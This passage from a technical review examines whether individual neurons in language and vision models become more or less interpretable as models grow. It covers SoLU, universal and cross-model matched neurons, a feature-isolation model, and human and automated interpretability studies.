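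About 35% of neurons in the ordinary models passed this test, with little change from the smallest model to the largest. With 60 neurons, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate rise or fall. If the share is constant, the number of neurons that seem interpretable grows in proportion to the total.

The experiment mainly tested a new activation function, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for values that stand out from the rest of the layer. Four neurons with the values 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. If one neuron has the value 4 and the others 0, it keeps almost all of its value, but if all four have the value 1, each drops to ¼. SoLU therefore favours features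 that have their own neuron over features spread across many neurons.

In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was only 42%, compared with 33% in the ordinary version. Elhage and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in one to two minutes. Alternatively, something about training very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect.

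Used on its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30% to 50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. If large models had enough neurons to do without superposition, they should lose less performance than small ones. But SoLU may have harmed training in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence that larger models still depend on superposition.

Elhage and colleagues removed the penalty by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations after SoLU. But this can restore features that SoLU had shrunk because they were spread over many neurons. Superposition can then remain in small activations, which evaluators miss if they look only at strong ones. The researchers later added a note saying that this had made them more pessimistic about their test. The flat trend in ordinary models has the same problem, since the test shows only that strong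 activations were about equally easy to explain at every size.

### Neurons in newer models

Neurons in recent open models are still polysemantic, judging by the counts in *NeuronScope*, but they can be more useful for interpretation than those counts suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for a model's features as sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed because they considered neurons too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues use this to trace how a model's neurons produce an output, without training an autoencoder.

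A small circuit is evidence that a model doesn't spread each feature over many neurons. But as in the weight-sparse models, the circuit's neurons may still do unrelated things elsewhere.

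## Neurons that recur across independently trained models

If a neuron mixes two unrelated features because of chance at the start of training, a second model trained from different random weights probably won't mix the same two. A neuron that responds only to French text is more likely to have a counterpart in the second model. Neurons that recur across independently trained models should therefore be less polysemantic than most, and researchers can find them without choosing features in advance or writing explanations. Counting them in models of different sizes is another way to test whether scale reduces polysemanticity.

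### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

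Among 98,304 candidates, some will correlate with a given neuron by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the resulting correlations. If a neuron's best counterparts correlate with it at 0.8 on average and the best mixtures at 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) met that threshold.

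The comparison with mixtures also tests whether features line up with neurons. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, as "French" and "dog" do after the 45-degree rotation, a neuron would be about as likely to have a counterpart among the mixtures as among real neurons. The universal neurons are therefore evidence that some features line up with single neurons, and that the same features do so in different models.

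Universal neurons have several properties expected of monosemantic ones. They tend to have large negative biases, like the monosemantic neurons in the toy networks of Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, and they are seldom active. Their values have very high kurtosis, whereas those of other neurons usually roughly follow a bell curve. Many universal neurons respond to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to places in Canada, places in Japan, or any token that follows a comma.

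The same method found 1.26% of neurons to be universal in Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. One explanation from Gurnee and colleagues is that universal neurons become scarcer as models grow, though they leave the question open. Size cannot explain the whole gap, because Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small both have 36,864 neurons. Pythia-160M has the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium, which has almost three times as many neurons in total.

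*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of GPT-2 models at several stages of training, found that the number of universal neurons rose steadily during training, especially in the deeper layers. Most neurons that were universal after 100,000 training steps were still universal after 300,000. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions, while switching off the others had little effect.

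### Matching neurons across model families

Comparing copies of one model says little about size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They call the recurring neurons Rosetta neurons, a name that Dravid and three colleagues had introduced in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). That earlier work matched the units of an image generator with those of other vision models, using 1,600 generated images. The newer method has four steps:

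1. Run two models on the same inputs. For language models, these are about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. For vision models, they are 50,000 images that one of the two models, an image generator, produces itself.
2. Line up the activations. One language model may read "seashell" as a single token while the other splits it into "sea" and "shell", in which case the second model's activations on the two parts are averaged. Vision models may divide an image into grids of different sizes, so the researchers resample one grid to fit the other.
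3. Compute the correlation between every neuron in the first model and every neuron in the second, across all positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match. If the closest match of neuron A1 is B7, but that of B7 is A4, then A1 and B7 are not a pair.

This rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can count as a match even if they are only loosely related. It also allows only one-to-one matches, so if each model has three nearly identical French neurons, some may go unmatched because their duplicates are matched instead.

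Larger models have more candidate neurons for every match, so the number of matches might grow with size regardless of what the models have learned. Dravid and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they matched untrained networks with random weights and found few matches and no consistent trend with size. Second, they shuffled the token positions in one of two trained networks, so that its activation on one token was compared with the other network's activation on an unrelated token. Each neuron kept its own distribution of values, but only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no trend.

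These tests show that the matches depend on the two models responding similarly to the same inputs. Neither test includes Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with random mixtures, so they don't show how many matches would appear between arbitrary directions in two trained models.

### More matches, but a smaller share

In both language and vision models, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, for example, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match is about 40% as large.

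The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, and the vision models were trained in quite different ways, such as pairing images with captions or filling in hidden parts of images. The power laws fit the counts very closely, but this is weaker evidence for some families than for others, because the comparison of Pythia with GPT-2 uses only three pairs of models, while the comparison of Pythia with OPT uses six. The exponents stayed in a similar range when Dravid and colleagues required neurons to recur in three families, and when they let each neuron have several closest matches instead of one.

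One family of vision models, DINOv3, showed no clear trend, although its predecessor, DINOv2, showed one. DINOv3's training adds a requirement that keeps some of the model's internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. The researchers suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons. If so, the trend depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

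Larger models in these families often train on more data too, which could account for some of the growth. To rule this out, the researchers compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, after the same amount of training at every size. These are the counts after 300 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matched | Share matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 2,555 |
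| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 5,366 |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 10,753 |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 33,708 |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 93,126 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of neurons grows 32-fold and the number of matches tenfold. The power law that best fits all five sizes has an exponent of 0.68. The share of neurons that match also depends heavily on the definition. In Pythia-160M, 8.6% match here, but only 1.26% were universal by the stricter standard of Gurnee and colleagues.

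The pattern took some time to appear. After 2 billion tokens, the largest model had 9,770 matches, almost twice its final number, and matches grew slightly faster than neurons from one model size to the next. Many of these early matches later disappeared. Between 52 billion and 300 billion tokens, however, the count in the largest model rose only from 5,154 to 5,178. Training on nearly six times as much text from the same source therefore added almost no matched neurons, but this comparison doesn't test the effect of more varied text.

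This finding does not necessarily conflict with the steady rise in universal neurons during GPT-2's training. Neurons counted as universal only if they exceeded a minimum correlation, and pairs that already match can become more closely correlated without changing the number of matches.

### Selectivity of the matched and unmatched neurons

If the neurons that match across models are monosemantic, they should be more selective than the rest. Dravid and colleagues found that the difference between the two groups grows as models get larger, which they call the Neuron Polarization Effect.

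For language models, the main measure was the excess kurtosis of each neuron's outgoing weights, which is high if the neuron strongly affects the prediction of a few tokens and hardly affects the others. The average for matched neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. For unmatched neurons it stayed low, and in Pythia it was close to zero at every size. The kurtosis of the neurons' activations showed a similar pattern in Pythia and in OpenCLIP, a family of vision models, rising with size for matched neurons and staying near zero or falling slightly for the others.

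For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that activated each neuron most. At each model size, it judged five separate samples of 100 matched neurons and five of 100 unmatched ones. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the proportion judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. The gap between the two groups was about the same however many images GPT-5.4 saw.

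In language models, the kinds of text that matched neurons respond to also changed with model size. The researchers took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and sorted them into code, mathematics, formal and scientific text, general prose, and conversation. They divided each category's share of these passages by its share of the tokens. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens, so if 24% of the top passages were code, the ratio would be 2. The ratios for code and mathematics were higher in larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, and in Pythia the ratios for general prose and conversation were lower. Random samples of unmatched neurons showed no such shift.

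This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that larger models represent rarer features. It also complicates the kurtosis result, because neurons that are active more rarely have higher kurtosis. Average kurtosis among matched neurons could therefore rise because larger models add neurons for specialised topics, without any neuron becoming less polysemantic. GPT-5.4's judgments don't have this problem, but they cover only vision models.

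### The JavaScript neuron

Dravid and colleagues tested how selective a matched neuron can be by using one to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six programming languages. From the matched neurons in Pythia-6.9B whose top passages in the Pile involved JavaScript, they chose the one with the strongest activations. For comparison, they chose an unmatched neuron from the same layer by the same rule. They then ranked every function in the collection by each neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection.

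| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 |
| Word statistics learned from JavaScript examples | 0.83 |
| Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language | 0.98 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 |

The researchers also trained GPT-2 XL on the selected code and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, where lower values mean better predictions. Perplexity was 6.73 before this training. It fell to 3.59 after training on randomly chosen code, 3.23 on code selected using the unmatched neuron, 3.02 on code selected using the matched neuron, and 3.01 on all the actual JavaScript.

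One neuron in this model therefore distinguishes JavaScript from other code almost perfectly. But the collection contains only code, so the neuron could also respond to some unrelated kind of prose and still score 0.98. The unmatched neuron isn't necessarily polysemantic either. It tended to respond to web code in general, including a lot of PHP, and a clean detector for web programming would also do badly as a JavaScript detector. The experiment covers only one neuron of each kind, so it can't show how large the typical difference is.

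In another experiment, the researchers switched off the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had a match in GPT-2, about 7% of the total. This worsened the model's predictions much more than switching off equally many unmatched neurons from the same layers. The matched neurons are unusually important, at least in this small model.

### A model of how features become isolated

Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share and the growing gap in selectivity with a mathematical model, in which a network divides a limited budget among its features. They rank the features by importance and assume that importance falls as a power of rank:

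wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

Each feature also has an isolation, sᵣ. To compute it, take the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly, and divide the variance in its activation that comes from this feature by the variance that comes from everything else. An isolation of 4 means that the feature accounts for 80% of the variance. For a network with N neurons, the model chooses the isolations that

maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

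where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a noisy neuron helps more than polishing a clean one. Raising a feature's isolation from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10.

In the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, since otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. The value of extra isolation is the slope of the feature's term, wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ). Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. There, the slope is simply the importance of feature r₀. Setting the two equal gives

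1 + sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β

Features beyond rank r₀ have no isolation. The network can still represent them, but only spread over many neurons.

We find r₀ by adding up the isolation of all features up to that rank. The sum of 1/r^β converges because β is greater than 1, so for large networks the total is roughly a constant times r₀^β. This total must equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β).

The last assumption is that a neuron has a match in another model if its feature's isolation reaches some threshold τ. The formula for sᵣ puts the last such feature at rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β). This rank is a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of matched neurons also grows as N^(1/β).

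Here is an example with β = 2 and a threshold of 3. Doubling r₀ from 10 to 20 takes about 4.3 times as many neurons:

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of feature 1 | 99 | 399 |
| Isolation of feature 2 | 24 | 99 |
| Isolation of feature 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Isolation of feature 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Matched neurons | 5 | 10 |
| Their average isolation | 28 | 61 |
| Total isolation | 145 | 618 |

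The number of matched neurons doubles, and their average isolation slightly more than doubles. For the Pythia models in the table of matches, the exponent of 0.68 corresponds to β = 1.47. With ten times as many neurons, the model predicts about 4.8 times as many matches (10^0.68) and about 2.1 times the average isolation among them (10^0.32).

Multiplying 4.8 by 2.1 gives about 10, the factor by which the number of neurons increases. This follows from the assumption that the budget is proportional to N, which keeps the average isolation per neuron the same at every size. The model predicts that larger networks concentrate isolation in a smaller share of their neurons, while the average for the others falls by about half. It doesn't predict that larger networks have cleaner neurons on average, and it can't be used as evidence that the average is constant, because it assumes this.

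### How far the model explains the data

The exponent is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has measured β independently and any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of β. Dravid and colleagues also ran simulations in which the number of matches grew at the predicted rate, but they had built the predicted isolation into the artificial activations. The simulations therefore show that the matching method can recover isolated features and do not test whether training isolates features in this way.

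Polarization is a better test because it follows from the same assumptions as the exponent. The model predicts that average selectivity rises among matched neurons, but most of this rise comes from a few very important features. In the example, feature 1 alone accounts for 399 of the 610 units of isolation among matched neurons in the larger network.

The proportion of matched neurons that pass a stricter threshold hardly changes with network size. Two of the five matched neurons in the smaller network have an isolation of at least 24, as do four of the ten in the larger one, so the proportion is 40% in both. At any given threshold, the formula gives a constant proportion for large networks. So if GPT-5.4 in effect applies a fixed standard of isolation, the formula doesn't predict the rise in the proportion of matched neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic, and something else must be responsible.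 Perhaps the most common features in vision models are hard to recognise as single features, and the rarer ones that larger models add are easier to recognise.

The falling share of matched neurons also depends on isolation having no upper limit. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, a feature can take up at most one dimension, so with the same kind of importance curve, the number of features with their own dimension grows in proportion to width. In the model of Dravid and colleagues, isolation has no maximum, so the most important features keep taking up most of the budget. If it had one, the number of matched neurons would eventually grow in proportion to N, and their share would stop falling.

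There are reasons to expect such a maximum. The model assumes a fixed amount of noise in every neuron, so a neuron can keep getting cleaner only if the variance of its activation keeps growing. The researchers limited the average variance across all neurons, but not the variance of any single neuron. The most important feature's isolation grows almost in proportion to N, so its neuron's variance would have to grow at least as fast.

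Finally, the model assumes that a network always has more features than neurons, however large it becomes. This contradicts the second premise of the capacity argument, that widening a layer adds units faster than features. If that premise is true for real networks, the model doesn't apply to them. The observed trends are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it.

### Matched neurons and monosemantic neurons

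A neuron can have a match and still be polysemantic. In the same model, two neurons that each carry a shared feature with isolation s have a correlation of s/(1 + s) if everything else they respond to is unrelated. When s is 4, the correlation is 0.8, which makes a match very likely, but a fifth of each neuron's variance still comes from other features. Rare second meanings would barely lower the correlation.

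Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the near-duplicate neurons they found within single models, such as 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. The duplicates may all respond to the same common feature, while each also responds to a different set of rare ones. Very few of them had nearly the same weights, which is consistent with this explanation but also with several neurons detecting the same feature with separate errors that average out.

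Neurons can also be monosemantic without having a match in another model. One model may have a single neuron for capital letters where another has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants and shouting, so at most one of the three can match it. Two large models might also have neurons for different rare features, such as two different minor villages. Larger models probably have more unmatched neurons like these, which would lower the share of matched neurons even if the share of monosemantic neurons didn't fall.

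The low kurtosis of unmatched neurons suggests that such cases are not very common, at least in Pythia and OpenCLIP. If a tenth of the unmatched neurons fired on 1% of inputs and were silent on the rest, each would have a kurtosis of about 95, and the group's average would be about 9.5 even if all the others scored zero. An average near zero fits better with neurons that combine many weak influences. That could mean superposition, misaligned features, or a single feature that is present to some degree in most inputs, such as sentence length.

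The average selectivity of all neurons can fall even as matched neurons become more selective. In the Pythia models with different seeds, the share of neurons that are matched falls from 16.8% to 5.3%. If unmatched neurons have an average kurtosis of zero, the overall average is the matched neurons' average multiplied by their share, so the matched neurons' average would have to more than triple for the overall average to rise.

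The proportion of monosemantic neurons is even less likely to rise. If 5% of a model's neurons have a match, those neurons can add at most 5 percentage points to the overall proportion, even if all of them are monosemantic. The proportion depends mostly on the other 95%, and in vision models GPT-5.4 judged fewer of the unmatched neurons to be monosemantic as model size increased.

Studies that choose neurons at random can also miss changes in neurons that recur across models. Elhage and colleagues examined 60 neurons per model and found that about 35% seemed interpretable at every model size. If 5% of a model's neurons have a match in other models, such a sample contains about three of them. Those neurons could become much less polysemantic with size without noticeably changing the overall percentage. The same is true of human studies that draw random units from vision models.

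## Model size and training-set size in vision models

Olah's conjecture began with the impression that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet. If that trend had continued, units in the larger and more accurate image classifiers of the following decade should have been easier to interpret too. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by asking people to predict how units respond to new images.

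The study compared nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Between them were ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50, the very deep DenseNet-201, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which applies the design of language models to patches of an image. The other three were a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained on a much larger dataset, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier.

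For each unit, participants saw nine photographs that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and picked the one they thought activates the unit more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and collected 30 answers per unit. Across all versions of the experiment, more than 1,900 people gave 133,310 answers about 767 units, and the analysis uses the 76,000 answers that passed checks for attention and effort.

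Participants were right about 80% of the time. None of the newer models scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B scored lower. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, and none met the threshold of 10 percentage points that the researchers had set for practical relevance. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate models did not have more predictable units. Neither did models whose classifications were more like those of people.

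In another version, the researchers replaced the 18 photographs with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit strongly or weakly. Participants did worse with these for every model tested. In this version, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored much higher than the ordinary one and higher than every other model except GoogLeNet, but it had no practically relevant advantage with photographs. Adversarial training may therefore have made the synthetic images clearer without making the units less polysemantic.

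### What an 80% score can hide

The researchers drew the new photographs from roughly the 200 ImageNet images that activate a unit most and the 200 that activate it least, or about one in 6,000 at each end. A score of 80% is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do on ordinary images.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs for ResNet-50 and its counterpart trained on more data. They took the photograph that activates the unit more from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the other from the matching point at the low end. They kept the same examples of what the unit responds to. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where about 12,000 photographs still activate the unit more. With synthetic examples, scores fell close to 50%. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs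 did not reliably stay predictable with less extreme ones.

Polysemantic units could cause such a drop if their weaker responses have different triggers from their strongest ones. The researchers considered this unlikely because the activations of the units they checked formed a smooth distribution without separate peaks. But a unit that responds to cats and cars over similar ranges of strength would also produce such a distribution. The drop could also occur simply because the two photographs differ less in how much they activate the unit. The harder task therefore shows that people understand only a small part of a unit's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from polysemanticity.

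Participants can still easily predict a polysemantic unit if the examples show all its meanings, and nine examples usually do. If half of a unit's strongest photographs show cat faces and half show car fronts, the chance that nine random examples all show the same one is 1 in 256. If cars make up only 10% of the strongest photographs, nine examples include no car 39% of the time, and the new photograph shows a car in 10% of trials. Participants would have to guess when both happen, in about 4% of trials, which would lower the score by only 2 points.

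People can even choose correctly without knowing what activates the unit. If all the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the answer must be the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about what it detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, the version of ViT-B in the original experiment.

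The original scores, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, are not directly comparable because the two models have different baselines. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and find that the order reverses: ViT-B/32 scores 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 scores 23 points above. Another reasonable correction assumes that participants either understand a unit and answer correctly, or don't understand it and do as well as in the control experiment. Under that assumption, participants understood the unit in about 57% of trials for both models. Correcting for the baselines therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but does not clearly favour ViT-B/32.

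Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also checked whether units that are active on fewer images are easier to predict, and found no meaningful relationship. Kurtosis mainly measures how rarely a unit is active, so this is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how easily people can understand the unit.

### How well the nine models test size and data

The largest of the nine models has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Vision models with 22 billion parameters existed in 2023, but their developers had not released them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel thought it unlikely that larger models would change the result. The trend across the nine models is weak evidence for this, because the models differ in much more than size. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B have different layers and training procedures, and almost a decade of other design changes separates them.

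ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 are a better comparison for the overcrowding argument, because they share a design and differ mainly in width. The wider model did not score meaningfully better. This is evidence against a large effect at this scale, but the experiment was designed to detect differences of about 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one.

The choice of units may also have favoured GoogLeNet. Its units all came from the last layer of each block, while the other convolutional networks' units also came from layers that only rescale activations. If units in rescaling layers are less predictable, this difference would make GoogLeNet look better than it is.

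To study the amount of training data, the researchers compared ResNet-50 and ViT-B models trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs with versions trained on 400 million captioned web images from LAION. The additional data made no practically relevant difference to the average score. But the LAION images are also more varied, and the LAION models learned to match images to captions, as CLIP does, while the ImageNet models learned to assign images to 1,000 classes. Because the amount of data, its variety and the training objective all changed together, a benefit from one could have offset harm from another, so the comparison can't rule out the diversity hypothesis.

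The average may also hide changes within the models. In the LAION models, units in later layers were easier to predict than those in earlier ones:

| Model | Training data | Correlation between a layer's depth and its score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | LAION | 0.39 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.26 |
| ViT-B | LAION | 0.64 |

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggest that training on large datasets might make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones. The correlations between layer depth and interpretability fit this, but they would also rise if early layers became less interpretable and later ones stayed the same. Training on captions could also be responsible, since captions describe whole scenes and the relations between objects, which later layers can represent better.

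### Scoring the units of 835 models

Collecting enough human answers to compare many models is too expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new photographs, the method takes the average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. It then converts the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

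The automated scores correlate with the human ones at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for individual units, where random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect method to about 0.82. The researchers then used the method to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, excluding units that people had already seen. In a new experiment, 236 participants did better on the easy units than on random ones, and worse on the hard units.

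Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The average score per model ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Layers that rescale activations scored slightly lower than convolutional layers, but this ranking covered nearly all of each model's layers, so GoogLeNet's lead in the human experiment was probably not just due to the choice of units.

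More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6. The human experiment found no such relationship with photographs, but it compared only nine models. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to size or training data, because a better design or training procedure can also make a model more accurate. The 835 models include more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50, some first trained on 100 million images or more. Comparing versions that differ only in their data would test the effect of data better than comparing all models by accuracy.

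The relationship with accuracy also appears when model size and training data stay fixed. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then fell for the rest of training as accuracy improved. They suggest the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

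If this is correct, the falling score may reflect subtler features rather than more polysemanticity. Even before training, the ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its random weights made many units sensitive to colour. The automated method also uses the weakly activating examples, so it can succeed by elimination, as people can.

Most of the difference between models comes from their worst units. The top units score around 0.95 in nearly all models, but some models also have a group that scores only slightly above 0.5, which makes it almost unpredictable. For example, if a fifth of a model's units score 0.55 and the rest score 0.93, its average is 0.85, compared with 0.93 for a model whose units all score 0.93. The top units are already close to the maximum, so the score can't show much improvement among them. It could therefore miss a change like the one in OpenCLIP, where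 matched neurons became more monosemantic with model size while the others became less so.

There is some evidence that polysemanticity contributes to low scores. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854. The autoencoders had ten times as many latents as the layer has units, and the latents averaged up to 0.922. The layer therefore contains directions that are more predictable than its units. Sparse autoencoders brought little improvement in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91.

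The results for width are more favourable to the size hypothesis. Zimmermann and colleagues divided each layer's width by a measure of its model's overall width to compare models with different designs. Relatively wider convolutional and linear layers had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.94. They take this as a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make models more interpretable.

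But this correlation comes from the averages of only five groups of layers, which hides how much individual layers vary. For batch normalisation, one kind of rescaling layer, the correlation was only 0.41. Depth could also explain the result, as the researchers acknowledge, because convolutional networks tend to have wider layers towards the end, and later layers had higher scores over much of the network. Even if a model's wide layers have clearer units than its narrow ones, widening every layer might not help.

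### Counting units that match labelled concepts

An earlier method gave a different ranking. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They tested each unit on 1,197 concepts:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
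2. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image, and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled with the concept by the area that is either marked or labelled.
4. Count the unit as a detector for the concept with the highest result, provided that this exceeds 0.04.

The main score for a layer is the number of different concepts it detects, so ten dog detectors count as one.

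By this count, ResNet-152 was the most interpretable architecture, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues concluded that deeper architectures seem to allow greater interpretability. Networks with more object detectors also tended to do better when the researchers used each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in photographs. Both results fit Olah's conjecture better than the later experiments do.

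However, the method mostly measures how many recognisable concepts a layer covers, not how polysemantic its units are. The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit's marked area and a concept's labelled area are equally large, an overlap of just under 8% of either area is enough for the unit to count as a detector. The other 92% of the marked area could show something else. Bau and colleagues found units in GoogLeNet that respond to two different things, such as horses and dogs or white ellipsoids and jets, but the method gives each unit only its best label. They report that other thresholds change the counts but leave the order of the networks stable, which makes the ranking by concept coverage more reliable.

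The number of concepts detected can also rise because a layer has more units. Bau and colleagues tested this by tripling the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units. The wider network detected many more concepts with almost the same accuracy. They also replaced the later layers with a simpler connection to the output, which may have contributed to the increase. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts.

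They suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of its ability to separate concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't have helped with its task. Either way, the ratio of different concepts to units fell by more than half between 768 and 2,048 units. Some of the extra units may have detected the same concepts as other units, so the share of monosemantic units could have fallen by less or not at all.

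The same method gives good evidence that units are special directions, at least in AlexNet. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. The results for BERT showed that this kind of comparison with random directions is necessary.

Networks trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, detected more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet to recognise single objects. Among versions of AlexNet, the one trained on the scene collection Places365 detected the most. A scene contains many objects, so a network that recognises kitchens may benefit from detectors for ovens and sinks. Places365 has about 1.6 million images and ImageNet about 1.2 million, so the amount of data is probably not the main reason for the difference.

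The result may also depend on Broden's labels. Broden includes many indoor and outdoor scenes with every object labelled, which suits a network trained on scenes. Separate units for the ears of different breeds would add little to an ImageNet network's score, because they would all match the same few labels. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit for an understandable concept scores poorly if the concept is missing from Broden.

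The training procedure could also matter, independently of network size and data. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet barely changed its accuracy, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but significantly lowered the number of detected concepts. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets features rotate away from individual units more easily. Researchers comparing old and new networks could easily mistake such effects for an effect of size.

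### Current vision transformers

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers, including some of the most widely used. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images for use in many tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's last layer and tested the latents that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of photographs.

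Participants saw examples of what activates a latent, with maps of where it is active. They then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph or described what it responds to. For the descriptions, the researchers measured how similar different people's answers were. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people. In the clicking task, a score of 50 is chance level.

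| Model | Training | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models are about the same size as ViT-B but scored lower. Training on broader data therefore didn't make their features easier to understand, but as with LAION, the objective changed along with the data. The difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 suggests the objective matters. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages features that are active in a small part of the image, and such features were generally easier to locate and describe.

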